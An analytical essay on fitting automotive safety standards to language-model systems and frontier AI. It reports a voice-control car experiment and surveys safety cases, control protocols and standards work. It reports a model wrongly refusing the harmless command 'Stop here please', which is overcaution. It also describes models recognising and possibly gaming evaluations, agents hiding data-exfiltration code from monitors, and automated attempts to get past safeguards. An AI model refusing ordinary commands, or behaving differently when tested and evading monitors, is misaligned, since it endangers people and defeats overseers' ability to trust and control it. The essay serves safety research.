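The team ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system for voice commands, in a sandbox. One program turns the driver's speech into text, and the language model takes that text and instructions for the situation and picks a script for the car to execute. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten for motorways, ten for intersections and ten for parking.

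| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 100 km/h in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105 s | 2.9 km |

Feakins and colleagues treated delay as a matter for ISO 21448 because an answer can come late without anything malfunctioning. Even the fastest of these response times is far too slow for an emergency. A faster language model would only partly help, because speech recognition alone took more than a second on average.

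The slowest model was one that reasons at length before it answers. The team began testing a larger model of this type but stopped because it took so long. They conclude that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars, but preview versions of two models are weak evidence for such a broad claim. A delay of several seconds also matters less when a passenger asks for a parking space near the stadium than when a driver wants the car to stop. The team is right, though, that the worst case matters more than the average.

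In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training probably misfired here, which would mean that a safety measure created a hazard in the car.

Feakins and colleagues classified the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 uses to mean behaviour that fits human values and what people expect the system to do. An engineer could just as well call it a functional insufficiency triggered by an ordinary phrase. The car keeps moving under either label, but the label affects where the engineer looks for a remedy.

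The other three models stopped. By the rule of three, 30 commands without a refusal only support a refusal rate below about one in ten, so the result does not show that the problem is solved, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the oldest of the four. The team presented the experiment as evidence that such failures can happen, not as a measure of how often they do.

Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. In one run, the speech program turned a request to leave easily after an event into Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still chose the exit script. In another, it returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 moved the car left. A model that acts sensibly on garbled input may be guessing well from the situation. In a car, it would be better for the model to ask for the request to be repeated.

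The team compared each model's choices with those of a simple keyword program, and they matched between 57% and 70% of the time. A match does not mean the choice was correct, because the keyword program responds to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, as all four models did.

Feakins and colleagues then tried to build a safety argument that the car would not steer too late, with one branch for delay and one for value alignment. They could not complete either branch. A carmaker that buys a finished model can use only some of the methods ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment. It can test the model, but it usually can't afford to retrain it on people's preferences, which ISO calls reward modelling. "Value specification" mostly means telling the model in plain words how to behave, and the paper repeats a criticism that this relies on the model to police itself. The team also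 could not say how a monitor would recognise a misaligned command.

A safety argument is supposed to stay incomplete when evidence is missing, so an incomplete one is partly a success for the standards. But the sections on value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800 don't specify what a carmaker would need to complete it.

### The model's provider and the car's builder

The paper separates "upstream" assurance, which concerns the general-purpose model, from "downstream" assurance, which concerns its use in a particular vehicle. The model's refusals originate upstream, and the carmaker can only work around them downstream. Feakins and colleagues ask what safety engineers and model providers owe each other, but do not propose a division of duties. They also ask whether a company could be required to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties without access to the model's internals.

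An ISO committee's *New Work Item Proposal* on generative AI also notes that no standard defines the stakeholders' responsibilities. It adds that holding someone responsible for a stage they don't control is inefficient.

The car industry usually settles this by contract, which works because the supplier is building the part for cars. A frontier model provider sells the same model to law firms and game studios, and a carmaker is unlikely to be an important enough customer to change how the model is trained. The carmaker also never sees the training data, so the dataset clause in ISO/PAS 8800 is of little use.

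ISO 26262 has a precedent for parts not designed for a particular car, such as microcontrollers. It calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker writes down its assumptions about how the chip will be used, develops the chip to suit them, and passes them on to the carmaker, which checks that they hold in its vehicle.

A model provider could do something similar. It might state the maximum delay it guarantees, the languages it has tested, how often the model refuses harmless commands, and how much notice it gives before changing or withdrawing a version. The carmaker would still be responsible for the consequences when the model gets a command wrong. The AI Act requires providers to describe a model's abilities and limits in general terms, which is a start but much less than a carmaker needs. Choosing which properties to list is the harder problem, because nobody knows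 which ones matter for a language model, whereas the list for a chip is fairly short.

### How a frontier model differs from a pedestrian recogniser

Talk2Drive at least gives the model a narrow task. Most of the automotive method depends on limits like this. Because a car has an operational design domain, its developer can argue that the test drives resemble customers' drives and that the measured failure rate is therefore a useful estimate of failures in customers' hands. A developer of a frontier model has no comparable sample of what millions of people will ask it to do next year.

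Some of those people will also be looking for failures. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate tampering, but deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about frontier models. Suppose a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks fails on one attempt in 100,000. That rate would be excellent for a component whose inputs arrive by chance. But by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an attacker who automates 300,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through.

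Car engineers also started with an agreed harm, injury to people, and a scale for grading it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frontier developers' policies and finds many shared elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But Nvidia and Cohere put more emphasis on risks in particular fields, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but not for likelihood.

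An ASIL needs an estimate of likelihood too. Engineers can look up how often people brake hard in heavy traffic, but there are no such statistics for terrorists who use a language model to make a pathogen. GovAI, a research organisation, therefore advised NIST against deciding on deployment by comparing estimates of probability and severity with a threshold. It wanted NIST to allow capability thresholds, where a company acts once a model can do something dangerous, however likely anyone is to use it that way. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't let a company weigh one risk against another, which was the purpose of the ASIL.

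When a car's software meets a situation it can't handle, the car can often slow down and stop. This is a reasonable default, though the Cruise case showed that it is not always safe. A chatbot's default is to refuse, which works well in a chat window but badly if the model is asked to stop a car. An agent that gives up halfway through moving a company's database may also leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. A developer that has published a model's weights has no fallback, because it can't recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls software.

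Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers validate a retrained network again before it goes back into cars, while frontier developers release new models several times a year. Talk2Drive gives a small example of why repeated testing matters. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 eliminated the refusal but raised the average delay by more than a second. A carmaker that tested only for the known defect would have approved the change. Small adjustments can also have side effects. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which further training on seemingly harmless data had unintended consequences.

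The last difference may be the most serious, because every other remedy relies on testing. Unlike a pedestrian recogniser on a test track, a frontier model may behave differently because it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still act as it would elsewhere, but the developer can no longer assume that it does, and more test results of the same kind would not show whether it does.

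The car industry has faced a similar problem outside functional safety. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Part of the response was to measure emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for a frontier model is to monitor real use, or to build tests that the model can't easily distinguish from it. However, investigators could eventually find Volkswagen's deception in the code because engineers had written it there, whereas developers don't write a frontier model's behaviour into code in that way.

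### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have nevertheless borrowed the safety case, and the objections to safety cases in cars come with it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls around the model would prevent one.
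- The model could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- Credible AI advisers, more capable than the human reviewers, judge the system to be safe.

The first has no real counterpart in the car industry, since nobody claims that a car can't kill someone. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied it to cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model to cause serious damage, identifies the abilities the model would need, and designs proxy tasks to test for them. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it can't provide much help with the attack. The template's structure of claims, arguments and evidence comes directly from established safety engineering.

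Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves 2 of 40 hacking tasks, and the developer's limit is 5. Another team gives the same model better tools and a hundred attempts at each task, and it solves 14. The first result measured the test set-up as much as the model. An assessor should therefore ask how much effort went into the test before looking at the score.

Arguments from inability also stop holding as models become more capable. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Developers of the strongest models will mostly need one of the other arguments to address the risk of cyberattacks.

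The second kind is closest to automotive practice. Much like Skoglund and colleagues' "safety cage" for a battery gauge, it relies on a monitor and assumes little about the network, which here is a language model. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. A red team builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data in a copy of the working environment, and the developers measure how often the safeguards catch it. The argument also requires that the red team drew out the model's full capabilities, that the safeguards work as well in reality as in the copy, and that the developers extrapolated cautiously from the results.

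This approach works fairly well even when a model recognises that it is being tested, because the red team supplies the bad behaviour instead of waiting for the model to show it. The monitor is the weak point. A battery monitor only has to compare a voltage with a limit, whereas a monitor for an AI agent has to judge whether a few hundred lines of code contain a hidden way to send data out, and the agent may be better at writing such code than the monitor is at reading it.

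The argument that a model is trustworthy is probably the hardest of the first three to support, because developers need to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested. The fourth argument assumes that someone has already shown the advisers to be trustworthy.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write safety cases for a living, criticise this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, arguing that AI alignment researchers have taken too little from the methods of safety assurance. Context, for example, is easy to lose. A safety case for a car covers the vehicle, its drivers and its roads over many years, whereas an inability argument may concern little more than a model and a set of tasks. Feakins and colleagues point to the "BIG argument", also from York, as one attempt to combine the technical, ethical and social parts of the case for a whole system.

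Clymer and colleagues took one lesson from the critics of safety cases. They suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, so that they don't hear only from the developer's advocates. This seems to protect against confirmation bias better than having the developer list its own doubts, provided the people writing the risk case get proper access to the model.

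### Is it too early for a standard?

The AI Security Institute thinks best practice should come before formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and offers to work with developers on best practice that could later inform those standards. The institute does not want to impose requirements.

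The automotive case is a good argument for this view because it shows how standards become outdated when the technology changes. IEC's advice against AI in safety software dates from the 1990s, and two decades later engineers were still trying to work out what it meant for neural networks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) makes a similar point about existing AI risk management standards, which date from before general-purpose models and change less often than the companies' own frameworks. If a committee had fixed a list of hacking tasks in 2024, the test would no longer distinguish one model from another. Companies and auditors would also have invested in it, and would be reluctant to replace it.

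Companies, however, are not waiting for a standard before they release models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities are assigned hazard categories with matching safeguards, while AI developers write their own rules. The proposal would have government agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months. That is very fast, given that biosafety levels, one of the systems it draws on, rest on long experience of how particular pathogens spread and what contains them. There is no comparable experience yet with loss of control over an AI system.

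The state laws make the lack of a common measure a bigger problem. If a company has to follow its own framework or pay a penalty, a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. For example, it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to "take appropriate measures" than a promise to delay any model that solves more than 5 of 40 hacking tasks. A shared standard would reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum.

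Outsiders can do part of this work in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a comparison can embarrass a company with a weak framework, but it can't force the company to improve it. It also assesses what companies have promised rather than what they do, which is harder to find out.

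Waiting also has a drawback that is easy to underestimate, because a committee still has to write the standard after it decides the time is right. If the INCITS project takes as long as ISO/PAS 8800 did, it will finish around September 2029, after several more generations of models have come out.

A smaller group could work faster than the ISO/IEC committee, which has a much broader membership. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a group of like-minded governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul as responsive and expert but low on legitimacy, and considers such a group suitable for setting safety thresholds. But legitimacy matters most for thresholds, because they determine how much risk everyone else has to live with. CEN and CENELEC had the same problem with legitimacy when they gave six drafts to a few experts.

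The choice is less stark if a committee treats the parts of the subject separately. Some practices are unlikely to be outdated in three years: keeping records of what testers tried, reporting incidents in a common format, giving independent evaluators enough access, naming the person who can stop a release, and planning early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) stresses managing risk before the final training run, when changing course is still relatively easy, and an ISO 26262 engineer would say the same about hazard analysis. Specific tests and thresholds could go into a separate document with an expiry date, as ISO does with a PAS.

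Committees find the first group easier to agree on, so there is a real danger that they would stop there. A frontier standard that covered only records and planning would let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, much as the EU's risk management draft does. It would still be an improvement on twelve frameworks that are hard to compare. But a developer could comply with it fully and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.
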